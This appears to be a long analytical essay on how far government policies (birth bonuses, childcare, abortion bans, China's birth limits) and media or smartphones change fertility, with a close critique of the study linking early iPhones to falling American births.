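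When the government announced the end of the benefit, births rose by a further 4 per cent just before the deadline, mainly because fewer women had abortions. González and Trommlerová also cite an estimate that about 2,000 babies due in early January 2011 were born in late December because their parents had scheduled an early delivery. After the deadline the birth rate fell by about 6 per cent, twice as much as it had risen when the benefit began. The recession probably explains part of the difference, since the fall was about four times as large in the provinces where unemployment had risen most. Other budget cuts also took effect at the same time.

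### What one more birth costs

A government can't tell which parents would have had a child anyway, so it pays all of them. If the average payment is $b$ and the payment raises births by a fraction $g$, then

$$\text{cost per additional birth}=b\,\frac{1+g}{g}.$$

Quebec paid about C$1.4 billion in allowances for the 736,424 children born from 1989 to 1996, or roughly C$1,900 per child. Milligan estimates that 643,356 of them would have been born anyway and that the allowance led to the other 93,068, an increase of 14.5 per cent. The province therefore paid allowances for nearly eight children for every additional birth, so each additional child cost about C$15,000.

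The less a birth benefit raises fertility, the more each extra birth costs. Spain paid €2,500 for each of about 1.76 million births and got some 69,000 extra ones, so each extra birth took about 25 payments, or €63,400. González and Trommlerová call this a minimum because it assumes that none of the extra children would otherwise have been born later. *Financial Incentives to Fertility*, a summary by Dani's Reading Notes of a paper that models the same benefit over a woman's lifetime, reports that the long-run effect is about half the short-run one. That would double the cost to about €127,000.

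These sums measure cost to the budget. Money paid for births that would have happened anyway still goes to families with a new baby, and a government may want to help them whether or not this leads to more births. A government that cares only about births can save money by paying for third children, as Quebec mostly did, since few families have a third without encouragement. But this does little for people struggling to have a first, and rising childlessness is a large part of the recent fall in fertility.

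### Whether the extra children are extra

Two studies of Quebec reach opposite conclusions about whether payments to parents raise completed fertility. *Tax incentives and fertility in Canada* (Parent and Wang, 2007) examined a family allowance from the mid-1970s. Quebec families who already had two or more children responded strongly at first. Later censuses of the same cohorts showed that their fertility then fell relative to the rest of Canada, leaving final family size unchanged. *Baby Bonus, anyone?* (Malak, Rahman and Yip) used completed fertility to evaluate the 1988 newborn allowance and found both a temporary and a permanent effect. Middle-income families responded most, and the response was large for third and later births.

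The Spanish benefit lasted only three and a half years, so González and Trommlerová had to use indirect evidence to judge whether it led to more children or only to earlier births. Women aged 20 to 24 who had a second child had it two months sooner after the first, which is a timing effect. But births, including first births, also rose among women aged 35 to 39, who had less time left to offset the increase by having fewer children later. Third and fourth births rose too, in a country where 91 per cent of births are first or second births. Some of the additional births were therefore probably additional children, but the share is unknown.

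### Childcare and parental leave

Unlike a one-off payment, childcare and leave reduce the earnings a parent loses over several years. *Effects of policy on fertility* (Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart, 2020) reviewed 57 papers with experimental or similar designs from Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia, and concluded that childcare and universal payments seemed to raise fertility most.

In 1997 Quebec replaced its newborn allowance with universal subsidised childcare. In *Fertility incentives in Canada*, Lee and Liu found that annual fertility rose in the long run. But when they used tax records to follow individual women, they found that completed fertility fell in two cohorts already in their childbearing years at the time of the reform, so annual births were misleading about even the direction of the effect on these women. The women also did more paid work. They may have had fewer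 children because they lost the C$8,000 bonus just when they might have had a third. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee and Liu report that younger women, who could plan around subsidised childcare, became more likely to have a first or second child.

Parental leave raises the same question about timing. *Can Uncle Sam Boost American Fertility?*, from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that favours higher marriage and birth rates, discusses a reform of German maternity pay. Births rose even among women near the end of their childbearing years, who had little time left to change when they had children. But their response was only about a quarter as large as younger women's, so perhaps 75 per cent of the overall rise was temporary. That estimate may be too high, because older women find it harder to conceive and might otherwise have responded more.

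Sweden's parental leave rules have shifted the timing of births nationwide. From 1980, a mother who had her next child within two years (later two and a half) could keep a benefit based on her earnings before the previous birth, even if she had since gone part-time. Couples had their second and third children closer together. The TFR rose to about 2.1 in 1990, then fell to 1.5 by the end of the decade, when a deep recession also discouraged births. Yet the women who lived through this swing had about two children each, much like those before them.

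Sweden's TFR has dropped to about 1.4, even though the country still has cheap childcare and long, well-paid leave. This time people are having fewer children, not just having them later. *Not just later, but fewer*, by Fallesen, Hellstrand and colleagues, describes this trend across the Nordic countries. Good family services may well keep Swedish fertility higher than it would otherwise be, but they did not prevent the fall.

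### Hungary, Poland, South Korea and China

Hungary has offered couples subsidised loans, housing grants and, for mothers of several children, a lifetime exemption from income tax. Its TFR rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to about 1.6 in 2021 and has since fallen below 1.4. Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026) describes this as a subsidy-driven boom followed by a bust, and raises the possibility that couples only had children earlier, not more of them. The rise and fall is consistent with this, but births fell across most of Europe after 2021, so the subsidies can't explain all of the bust. Data on completed fertility can't show whether couples had more children until the mid-2030s.

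Poland promised parents much more than Spain did. Its universal child benefit, begun in 2016, pays families every month until a child turns 18. *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty* (2024) puts the total at $27,000 per child, against $3,900 for the Spanish cheque. Poland's TFR rose from about 1.3 before the benefit to 1.45 in 2017, then fell to about 1.1 by 2024, even though the government had increased the benefit. Without a comparable country that paid nothing, we can't tell how much lower Polish fertility might have gone without the payment, but the payment fairly clearly did not produce a lasting rise.

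South Korea's TFR has climbed from 0.72 in 2023 to about 0.8. By then the government had raised its support to about 1 million won (roughly $700) a month in a baby's first year. But the number of weddings also rose by nearly 15 per cent in 2024, partly because couples had put them off during the pandemic, and few South Korean children are born outside marriage. Much of the rise in fertility may therefore be delayed first births. The whole country received the benefits at once, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the weddings. More second births, and fewer women still childless at 40, would be better evidence that completed fertility is recovering.

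In July 2025, China announced its first national child subsidy, which pays 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. Babies conceived in response to the announcement would not have been born before the spring of 2026, so China's TFR of 0.93 in 2025 is not evidence that the subsidy has failed. But there is little reason to expect a large effect. The subsidy totals about $1,500 per child, less than half the dollar value of the Spanish cheque, though Chinese incomes are also lower than Spanish incomes were at the time.

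### Romania's abortion ban

Dictatorships have gone much further than offering subsidies, and their policies give some idea of the limits of what governments can do. In 1966 Romania's communist government issued Decree 770, which outlawed most abortions and cut off the supply of modern contraceptives. The decree took families by surprise, and the TFR nearly doubled in a year. The rate soon began to fall again as couples found other ways to avoid births.

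Geruso and Spears compare Romania with Bulgaria, a communist neighbour whose annual fertility had followed a similar path before the decree. A difference-in-differences study of annual births would find a huge effect in 1967. But completed cohort fertility did not rise much relative to Bulgaria's while the decree was in force. A woman who had an unplanned baby in 1968 could still have the number of children she wanted by avoiding a later pregnancy.

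Stone (2026) disputes this in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*. Stone campaigns for higher birth rates but regards the decree as an atrocity. The analysis compares Romania with several neighbouring countries and estimates how much of each cohort's fertile life fell under the ban. In this analysis, the Romanian women most exposed to the ban had more children than women of the same age in any of the comparison countries, and the difference shrank for later, less exposed cohorts.

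Stone also argues that money mattered. The decree came with larger child allowances and tax breaks, which were worth most to families with four or more children. Women who already had four children could still get legal abortions. Stone's figures for each birth order follow.

| Birth order | Change in birth rate, 1966–1970 | Abortion newly restricted? | New financial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
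| First | +4% | Yes | Large |
| Second | +54% | Yes | Small |
| Third | +165% | Yes | Small |
| Fourth | +208% | Yes | Large |
| Fifth | +53% | No | Moderate |

The rise in fifth births looks like an effect of money, because the abortion rules for those pregnancies hadn't changed, but two other changes could have contributed. Far more women were now having a fourth child and could go on to have a fifth, and contraceptives had become scarce for them too. Money is a less likely explanation for third births, which nearly tripled with little new incentive.

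Stone's is the better test of completed fertility because it uses more countries and accounts for women's ages when the decree took effect. It suggests that a harsh enough ban can raise lifetime births while it lasts, though by much less than the 1967 surge implied. In a 1975 survey, Romanians said they wanted 2.22 children on average, fewer than they were having, and fertility plunged after the regime fell in 1989. While the ban was in force, deaths from botched abortions rose steeply and the state filled orphanages with abandoned children.

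An abortion ban can even reduce fertility. In a model from *Equilibrium Effects of Abortion Restrictions on Cohort Fertility* (Lawson and Spears, 2024), an unintended early birth can prevent a woman from getting the education that would have prepared her to raise a larger family later. Lifetime fertility falls if this prevents more births than the ban adds. Not every coerced birth adds a surviving child, either. *Beneath the ban of abortion* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Zoabi, 2026) found that births rose sharply after the Soviet Union banned abortion in 1936, but so did deaths among children and among women who had unsafe abortions.

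### The one-child policy

China used coercion to lower fertility, and how much the coercion achieved is still disputed. Its TFR fell from about six in 1970 to below three in 1979, before the one-child policy took hold. During those years, officials pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and stop having children sooner. The rules became far stricter after 1980, yet fertility took another decade to fall below replacement.

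Chinese officials have credited birth control with preventing 400 million births. Sceptics reply that this figure assumes fertility would otherwise have stayed high, although it fell steeply in Thailand and South Korea without comparable force. Those who believe the effect was large point out that China was much poorer than South Korea when its fertility fell. They also note that local officials used heavy fines, forced abortions and sterilisations, which would have been unnecessary if few couples had wanted another child.

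Part of the disagreement is about which policy is being judged. The 400 million figure includes births supposedly prevented by the campaign of the 1970s. China's birth control policies since 1970, taken together, probably lowered fertility considerably, and sooner than development alone would have. The one-child rule by itself accounts for much less of the decline, because fertility fell most steeply before the rule was introduced.

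In 2016 China began allowing every couple to have two children. Births rose that year, then fell every year through 2023, so the limit was evidently no longer what kept most families small. But it may have had a lasting effect by leading people who grew up among only children to see one child as normal.

### Is it easier to lower fertility than to raise it?

Singapore has tried both to lower fertility and to raise it. In the 1970s its government told couples to stop at two children, and penalised larger families in housing and school admissions. Fertility fell below replacement within a few years. In 1987 the government reversed course and began encouraging couples to have three or more if they could afford them. Singapore's total fertility rate is now 0.87.

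The two campaigns faced different conditions, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that states can lower fertility more easily than raise it. In the 1970s, incomes, schooling and women's employment were all rising, and fertility was falling with them. These changes helped the campaign to lower fertility and hindered the later one to raise it. The same is true of China, so part of the decline credited to these policies would have happened anyway.

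There are still reasons to expect that governments can lower fertility somewhat more easily than they can raise it. Geruso and Spears point out that a woman who has a child earlier than planned can have fewer later, while a woman who misses her chance early in life may struggle to catch up. A state that wants fewer births can also supply contraceptives, which are cheap and let people keep their families as small as they want. People who want larger families may lack time, a dependable partner or a big enough home, and governments can't supply those as cheaply.

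Governments may also lower births without intending to. *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) describes models in which parents have children partly so that the children will support them in old age. In these models, a public pension reduces fertility by making that support less necessary. Some researchers think the growth of pensions contributed substantially to the fertility decline of the twentieth century, but hardly anyone would propose abolishing pensions to raise the birth rate.

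### Have pronatal policies failed, or have they been too small?

Geruso and Spears conclude, in a passage quoted by the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), that no pronatal policy has durably returned low fertility to replacement. A policy can still raise fertility while falling far short of that target. Quebec had almost exactly as many births in 1996 as in 1988, and a minister called its newborn allowance a "lamentable failure". But the number of women in their twenties had dropped by a fifth over those years, and Milligan estimates that without the allowance there would have been about 14,000 fewer births in 1996 alone.

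Pronatalists reply that governments have never offered enough to find out. Rich countries spend an average of 2.4 per cent of GDP on family benefits, but the incentive to have one more child is often tiny. The Spanish cheque covered a baby's costs for the first five or six months. At the same rate, eighteen years of costs would have come to between €90,000 and €104,000, and the cheque would have covered less than 3 per cent of that, so it is unsurprising that it persuaded few people to have another child.

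By a rough calculation, a government would have to pay about €42,000 per child, a little under half the cost of raising one, to lift a TFR of 1.4 to the replacement level of 2.1. That rise takes 50 per cent more births, and the calculation assumes that a payment of €2,500 increases births by 3 per cent and that larger payments work in proportion. With Spain's birth numbers of the time, the policy would cost about €30 billion a year, or nearly 3 per cent of the country's GDP. If only half of the response lasts, both sums double. This would be very expensive, though some governments spend more than that on pensions or defence.

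However, births probably don't rise in proportion to payments. Poland's payment was seven times as large as Spain's, so a proportional effect would have raised births by about 20 per cent. Poland's TFR rose by little more than half of that at its peak, then fell. The comparison is unfair to Poland in one respect, because at first most families there received nothing for a first child. Still, the couples who are easiest to persuade presumably respond to the first few thousand euros, and the rest may need much more. A really large sum, which no country has tried, might also work differently, by letting a parent stay at home for years or buy a bigger flat.

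The benefits governments have introduced appear to raise fertility slightly. A 3 per cent rise on a TFR of about 1.4 is 0.04 children per woman, so if half of the effect lasted, the Spanish cheque added about 0.02 to completed fertility. Quebec's allowance was larger for third children and drew a stronger response, and on the same assumption it might have added 0.1.

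## How much do television and smartphones change fertility?

Television and phones reach far more people than a baby bonus does. Soap operas can show viewers smaller families, and phones can take up time people used to spend together.

### Soap operas in Brazil and cable in India

The Brazilian network Globo spread area by area from the mid-1960s, and its evening soap operas, called novelas, became the country's most popular programmes. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999. Of the leading female characters under 50, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one, at a time when many Brazilian women had five or six.

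La Ferrara and colleagues used census records to compare births before and after Globo's signal reached an area with births in areas that did not yet have it. A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent, once she could receive Globo. An extra 1.6 years of schooling went with a fall of about the same size. Two findings suggest the novelas were responsible, not television in general. Parents in areas with Globo named their children after novela characters, and births did not fall when a rival network arrived that showed mostly imported programmes.

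The effect was strongest among poorer women and among those in the middle and later part of their childbearing years. This looks more like women deciding to stop having children than postponing a first child, so completed fertility probably fell too. Brazil's TFR was a little over four around 1980, so a 5 per cent reduction at every age would lower it by about 0.2 children per woman. That is larger than most of the effects of cash, but a small part of Brazil's decline from about six children per woman to under three in three decades.

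Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, surveyed women in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, while 21 of the villages were getting cable television for the first time. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a son. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with five years of education. Births also fell, but mainly because women waited longer between children. Three years of surveys were too few to show whether the women would have fewer children in total or the same number over a longer period.

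### The dispute over "16 and Pregnant"

In June 2009 the American channel MTV began "16 and Pregnant", a reality series that followed teenagers through pregnancy and the first months with a baby. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, studied whether it reduced teenage births. Because teenagers might watch the series more in areas where pregnancy was already on their minds, they predicted each area's viewership from MTV's audience there before the series began. Teenage births fell faster where MTV had been popular, and Kearney and Levine concluded that the series cut them by 4.3 per cent over its first year and a half, about a quarter of the total fall in that period. Internet searches and Twitter posts about birth control also rose when episodes were shown.

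Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) reanalysed the same births in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. The effect disappeared once they allowed trends in birth rates to vary with an area's racial and ethnic make-up or unemployment. They also found an apparent effect when they set the start date years before the series began. Kearney and Levine replied that birth rates in the two kinds of area had not diverged between 2005 and the start of the series, and that one false result from an earlier period does not rule out a real break in 2009.

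The critics have the stronger argument. Places where MTV was popular evidently differed from other places in ways that affected teenage births before 2009, and the recession affected them differently too. The searches show that the series made some viewers think about contraception, but we can't tell from them how many births that prevented.

### A randomised radio campaign

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding who hears a broadcast. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen did this in Burkina Faso for *The Media or the Message?* (2021). Eight of 16 local radio stations, chosen at random, ran an intensive family planning campaign for two and a half years. The researchers also gave radios to about 1,500 women who had none, some in areas with the campaign and some in areas without.

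The use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage points in the campaign areas. Among women who received a radio but lived outside those areas, it fell by 5.2 points, and their views on gender roles became more conservative. Radio could therefore raise or lower contraceptive use, depending on what the stations broadcast. This is the most trustworthy of the broadcasting studies, but it measured contraception over a short period in a country with high fertility. A woman who starts using contraception may be spacing her children or having fewer.

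### How AT&T's monopoly created a test of the iPhone

Researchers can study television's effect by comparing places that received the signal at different times. Smartphones spread almost everywhere within a few years, so it is hard to find people without them for comparison. Myers and Hooper found a possible exception in the iPhone's first years. From June 2007 until February 2011, Apple sold the phone in the United States only through the carrier AT&T. Web browsing, email and apps barely worked without AT&T's mobile broadband, so an iPhone was of little use in counties outside that network. For example, the network covered all of South Dakota but none of Montana.

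Myers and Hooper used a map of AT&T's coverage at the end of 2010 to compare 914 exposed counties, where the network reached more than 90 per cent of residents, with 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10 per cent. They left out the 794 counties in between. Because pregnancy takes nine months, they treated 2008 as the first year in which the phone could have affected births.

Between 2007 and 2011, births to teenagers fell by 26.0 per cent in the exposed counties and by 13.8 per cent in the comparison counties. This gap can't be read as the effect of the iPhone, because the exposed counties were much more urban and had higher incomes. On average, 66 per cent of people in an exposed county lived in urban areas, against 28 per cent in a comparison county, and median household income was $74,000 against $56,300. *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026)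 cites official figures showing that the TFR fell by 18 per cent in large metropolitan counties and 12 per cent in rural ones from 2007 to 2017. The larger fall in teenage births in the exposed counties could therefore reflect an urban trend rather than the effect of the phone.

Myers and Hooper used two methods to try to make the groups comparable. The first, entropy balancing, gives more weight to comparison counties that resemble the exposed ones, so that the two groups match in their Black, Hispanic and urban population shares and their Republican vote. It then compares changes in births, adjusting for local unemployment, poverty, income and house prices. The second, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights comparison counties so that their birth rates before 2008 moved in parallel with those of the exposed counties. It also gives more weight to the pre-2008 years that best predict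 later birth rates. The estimated changes in birth rates, averaged over 2008 to 2011, were as follows.

| Age of mother | Entropy balancing | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not significant) | −2.5% |

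For young women, the second method gives roughly double the effect of the first. Myers and Hooper attribute the difference to a fall in young women's births in the exposed counties that began in 2006, before anyone could buy an iPhone. They say the second method includes this earlier fall in its forecast of births without the iPhone. This explanation is puzzling, because if births were already falling faster in those counties, allowing for that should leave less of the later fall to attribute to the iPhone.

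### Where the 33–52 per cent comes from

The study became famous for its estimate that the iPhone explains between a third and a half of the fall in American births from 2007 to 2011. To get from counties to the country, Myers and Hooper estimated how many births each county would have had without the phone:

$$B^{*}_{c,t}=B_{c,t}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau_t\,a_c}{0.98}\right)$$

Here $B_{c,t}$ is the actual number of births in county $c$ in year $t$, $a_c$ is the share of its people with AT&T coverage, and $\tau_t$ is the estimated (negative) effect on the log birth rate. The 0.98 is the difference in average coverage between the exposed and comparison counties. Myers and Hooper did this for each age group and added up the results.

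The teenage birth rate fell by 10.3 births per 1,000 between 2007 and 2011, from 41.5 to 31.2. By the second method's estimate, the 2011 rate would have been 34.4 without the iPhone, so the phone accounts for 3.2 births per 1,000, or 31 per cent of the fall. The first method gives 21 per cent. The rate for all women aged 15 to 44 fell by 6.2 births per 1,000. The two methods attribute 2.1 and 3.2 of these to the iPhone, which gives the range of 33 to 52 per cent.

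The iPhone's share of the overall fall is higher than its share of the fall among women under 30, which is only 20 to 35 per cent. This is because births to women aged 30 to 44 rose slightly in those years, and Myers and Hooper estimate that they would have risen more without the iPhone. Those missing births count towards the phone's share of the overall fall. If about half of women aged 15 to 44 were over 30, then around three-tenths of the births attributed to the iPhone come from this older group. Without them, the overall share would be roughly 23 to 37 per cent. Myers and Hooper advise caution about the estimates for older women and rest their main claims on those aged 15 to 24, so the famous overall figure depends partly on estimates they trust less.

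### Tests with the wrong date and the wrong carrier

A placebo test repeats an analysis where no effect should exist. Myers and Hooper first pretended that the iPhone had arrived in an earlier year, between 2003 and 2006. The synthetic method mostly passed, with estimates near zero for young women. Entropy balancing did badly, because in five of the six age groups at least one false date produced a larger effect than the first-year estimate using the real date.

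They also tested networks that had no iPhone. Verizon and Sprint offered mobile broadband in 2008 and 2009 but sold few or no modern smartphones until late 2009, when they began selling Android phones. If good coverage were only a sign of places where births were going to fall anyway, births should also have fallen where these carriers had good coverage during that period. In ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), Myers says the strongest evidence for the study's conclusion is that coverage by these carriers had no effect on births until they had smartphones to sell.

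The placebo tests support an effect on teenagers reasonably well, but an effect on older women much less. Among teenagers, neither carrier's coverage had a clear effect in 2008 and 2009, as the argument requires. But in those years Sprint's coverage was associated with about 3 per cent fewer births at ages 20 to 24, one of the two groups on which the study relies, and Verizon's with 3 to 5 per cent fewer at ages 25 to 39. Smartphones cannot explain those falls. In 2011, after Android phones had arrived, births to teenagers fell by about 8 per cent in Sprint's areas. The estimated fall for Verizon was about 3 per cent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

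### Richer counties, a recession and 77 comparisons

The demographer Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, disputes that this was a natural experiment at all. AT&T built its network where it expected to make money, in dense and prosperous places, so coverage was not close to random. Reweighting can correct for this only if enough comparison counties resemble the exposed ones, and few did. Statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size,

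$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on county $i$. If 100 counties all count equally, the effective number is 100. If one of them carries half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest, it is about four. For entropy balancing, the 1,399 comparison counties were worth only 77.

Myers and Hooper report that number themselves, and it is one reason they prefer the synthetic method, which does not use those weights. Dowd objects that the synthetic method could match counties only on the years from 2003 to 2007, when American birth rates were fairly flat. Many counties might look like a good match over such a short, flat period and still respond differently to a shock.

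The largest recession in eighty years was such a shock. It began in December 2007, as the iPhone was spreading, and the housing crash hit many urban areas especially hard. Myers told CBS News that the effect had at first looked too big, but that it remained after every attempt to explain it away, including controls for economic conditions (*America's birth rate has plunged. Are smartphones to blame?*). But adjusting for unemployment and house prices assumes that a given rise in unemployment affects births equally in a city and a rural county, which Dowd doubts. The false-date tests can't settle the question either, because they use only years before the recession.

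Myers and Hooper's strongest reply is to compare counties within the same state, which removes any shock that hit a whole state at once. The effect on teenagers remains. Another check, meant to exclude early Android phones, reduced the exposed group to 369 relatively rural counties. The synthetic estimate for these counties was between 4 and 5 per cent for teenagers and just under 4 per cent for women aged 20 to 24. These estimates are little more than half as large as the main ones, though Myers and Hooper call them similar. Rural residents may have bought fewer iPhones, or the full estimate may include an urban trend unrelated to phones.

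Dowd proposes testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures or drug overdoses after 2007, which an iPhone should not affect. If it does, coverage is probably picking up the recession. If it predicts only births, the case that the iPhone lowered them becomes much stronger. Myers and Hooper's placebo tests do not include one like this. The *ProMarket* article, published a month after Dowd's criticism, argues that the recession can't be the cause because births kept falling after it ended. That is a good argument about the long decline since 2007, but it does little to support an estimate that stops in 2011, when unemployment was still high.

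### Could so few phones prevent so many births?

Few American adults owned an iPhone in the years the study covers. Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026) puts ownership at 1.6 per cent in 2008, 3.6 per cent in 2009 and 5.5 per cent in 2010. The phone cost $499 at launch, plus a two-year contract. Its app store did not open until July 2008, and Instagram did not launch until October 2010.

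Myers and Hooper anticipated this objection. By May 2011, about 14 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men aged 20 to 24 in areas with AT&T coverage owned an iPhone. If couples formed at random, the chance that at least one partner had one was

$$1-(1-0.140)(1-0.152)\approx 0.27.$$

By 2011 the estimated fall in births at these ages was between 3.7 and 10.1 per cent. If 27 per cent of couples accounted for the whole fall, they must have had 14 to 37 per cent fewer births than they otherwise would. Among teenagers the reduction would need to be 40 to 56 per cent. Myers and Hooper think the true effect on owners may be smaller, because a phone can also affect people who don't own one. For example, if a group of friends stops holding parties, people without phones also lose the chance to meet a partner there.

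The calculation is hardest to believe for the earliest years. When Myers and Hooper looked only at births in 2008 and 2009, they still found falls of about 6 per cent among teenagers and 4 per cent at ages 20 to 24. Parents conceived most of those babies between spring 2007 and spring 2009. If young adults owned iPhones at the 2008 rate for all adults, only 3 to 4 per cent of couples would have included an owner, so births could not have fallen by 4 per cent even if none of those couples had a child. If young adults were three times as likely as others to own one, couples with an iPhone would still need to have had about 40 per cent fewer births. Effects on owners' friends could explain the rest only if one phone among dozens of people changed how the whole group spent its time.

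The Washington Examiner's *Did the iPhone cause a baby bust?* notes that American births first fell year on year in the second quarter of 2008, nine months after the iPhone's launch and before the stock market crash. This timing seems to support the phone as a cause, but a response that fast would have had to come from the first buyers.

Myers and Hooper's evidence on behaviour also fits teenagers poorly. They suggest that the iPhone replaced time with friends, offered pornography as a substitute for sex, or made it easier to find out about contraception. In the national survey they use, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month was about the same in 2002 (24 per cent) and 2017–2019 (25 per cent), while among those aged 25 to 29 it fell from 75 to 61 per cent. Over the same period, the share of sexually active teenagers who had used contraception the last time they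 had sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent. Teenagers, the group with the largest estimated effect, therefore seem to have avoided births mainly by using contraception more. Myers accepts that the county data can't show how the iPhone affected births.

Early iPhones may have reduced births to teenagers a little, but the estimate that they account for a third to a half of the national decline is probably much too high.

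### Teenage births in 128 countries

The 2008 iPhone provides only a small part of the evidence that smartphones lower fertility. *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) studied teenage birth rates in 128 countries and dated the arrival of smartphones in each by when the iPhone went on sale and mobile phones became common. In 19 rich countries, the median rate fell by 2.2 per cent a year before that date and 6.9 per cent a year afterwards. The decline sped up in the same way in Australia, which avoided the Great Recession. Relative to each country's overall birth rate, the change was largest among teenagers, smaller at ages 20 to 24 and close to zero among older women.

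This is better evidence against the recession as the main cause of the fall in teenage births than anything in the AT&T study. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also claim only that phones sped up a decline already under way, which answers the objection in *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Doesn't Hold Up* (Brown, 2026) that fertility was falling centuries before the iPhone.

They explain the sudden change with a model in which teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. A teenager spends free time on the phone instead of in person if

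$$\beta+\delta m-p>\alpha(1-m)+\theta.$$

Here $m$ is the share of friends already on the phone, $p$ is the phone's price, and $\beta$ is its usefulness to someone with no friends on it. The numbers $\delta$ and $\alpha$ measure how much it matters to have friends in the same place, online or in person, and $\theta$ is the teenager's own taste for company. As the price falls, a few people switch, and each one makes going out slightly less rewarding for the rest. Past a certain point nearly everyone switches, even though the price has fallen smoothly. A teenager who then gives up the phone gains little, because hardly anyone is out to meet.

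In this model the change comes when a large share of teenagers has phones. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo date it to 2006 and 2007, after the share of American teenagers with any mobile phone rose from 45 per cent in 2004 to 63 per cent in 2006. Most of these were ordinary phones for calls and texts. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo treat the iPhone as a marker of the new era, not as the cause, so their account does not support the idea that a few thousand early iPhones in a county could have stopped people there from going to parties.

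The time-use evidence fits their account over the longer run. Between 2003 and 2019, the time Americans aged 15 to 19 spent socialising in person fell from 68 to 38 minutes a day, while their leisure time on computers rose from 22 to 96 minutes. The share of school students in sports teams hardly changed, so the decline was in time without adults in charge. Among girls aged 15 to 17, pregnancies fell by 70 per cent between 2007 and 2020, and about the same share of pregnancies ended in abortion in both years. The fall came from fewer conceptions, which either less sex or better contraception could explain.

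Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimated the effect within the United States in two ways and got very different answers. In one, they used the ruggedness of the land to predict which counties got good broadband and 4G, because mountains make it expensive to lay cables and build masts. Taken literally, this estimate implies that the spread of broadband, by about 55 percentage points, cut teenage births by around 65 per cent, which is nearly the whole fall. When they followed the same counties over time, they estimated that the same spread of broadband lowered births by 4.6 per cent. The estimate for 4G was smaller still, and disappeared once they allowed city and rural counties to follow different trends.

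They argue that the two approaches measure different things, and that 4G arrived too quickly in each kind of county for the second approach to work well. But mountains affect much more than broadband. Rugged counties are also poorer, and adjusting for income cuts the terrain estimates by more than half. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo leave income out because better internet access may itself raise incomes. That is reasonable, but mountain counties had other reasons to be poor long before the internet. The smaller estimate is more credible, at least for broadband. Given the international pattern, something about digital life still probably lowered teenage births in many countries at once, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

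### When faster internet raised fertility

Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019), in *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?*, found an effect in the other direction. Early German broadband ran over copper telephone lines, and the signal weakened with distance from the local exchange. Engineers had placed the exchanges decades before the internet, so some households could not get broadband for reasons that had little to do with their plans for children. Billari and colleagues used this difference in access to estimate broadband's effect on births.

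Access to broadband raised fertility among women aged 25 and over with more education. It did not raise fertility among less educated women, men or younger adults, and fertility showed signs of falling among the young. The women who gained access were more likely to work from home or part-time and spent more time with their children. For them, the internet seems to have mattered more as a way to keep a career after having a child than as entertainment. Under Kearney and Levine's "shifting priorities" explanation, more entertainment at home should make children less attractive.

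The German result is compatible with a fall in teenage births. Phones may lead teenagers to see less of their friends, while broadband may let women in their thirties combine a job with having a baby by working from home. A technology's effect on births therefore depends on who uses it and what it replaces. A chatbot that acts as a romantic partner could replace dating much more directly than an early iPhone did.

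### Would the effects last?

Myers and Hooper's synthetic estimates are that the iPhone reduced annual births per 1,000 women by 2.6 at ages 15 to 19 and by 5.7 at ages 20 to 24. If these estimates are correct and applied throughout a woman's life, the five years in each age group would together mean about 0.04 fewer children per woman. Adding the less reliable estimates for older women brings the reduction to about 0.07. For comparison, the Spanish baby cheque raised the TFR by about 0.04.

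Even this is an upper limit on the lasting effect of those early phones, because some women may only have postponed a birth, and four years of data are too few to tell. Later phones may well have had larger effects, since almost everyone now owns one and they hold people's attention much better. But those effects are hard to measure, because there is no longer a large group of Americans without smartphones to use for comparison. It would be just as hard to attribute a fall in births to a newer technology that spread everywhere at once.

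Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that American women born in 1975 finished with an average of 2.16 children. Women born in 1990, who were about 17 when the iPhone appeared, had an average of 1.62 by age 33. If birth rates stay at their 2023 levels, they will have about 0.38 more and finish with 2.00. Some of the decline would then be permanent, but the loss would be only 0.16 children per woman. That loss reflects all causes together, so phones can be responsible for no more than part of it.

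### Are fewer unintended births a loss?

The fall in American births since 2007 has been steepest for young women and for unintended births. Until recently, most people counted this as a success. Dowd recalls that teenage pregnancy was itself once called a crisis, and Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026) raises the awkward question of how far people want teenage fertility to fall.

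Planned and unplanned births count the same for a pension system or a population forecast, but they affect the fertility gap differently. If a phone helps a 17-year-old find contraception, and she later has the two children she always wanted, annual births fall for a while but nobody ends up with fewer children than they hoped for. She has more control over her life, which is the opposite of disempowerment. If the phone instead keeps her from learning to meet people, and she is still single at 40, the missing birth at 17 is an early sign of a real loss.

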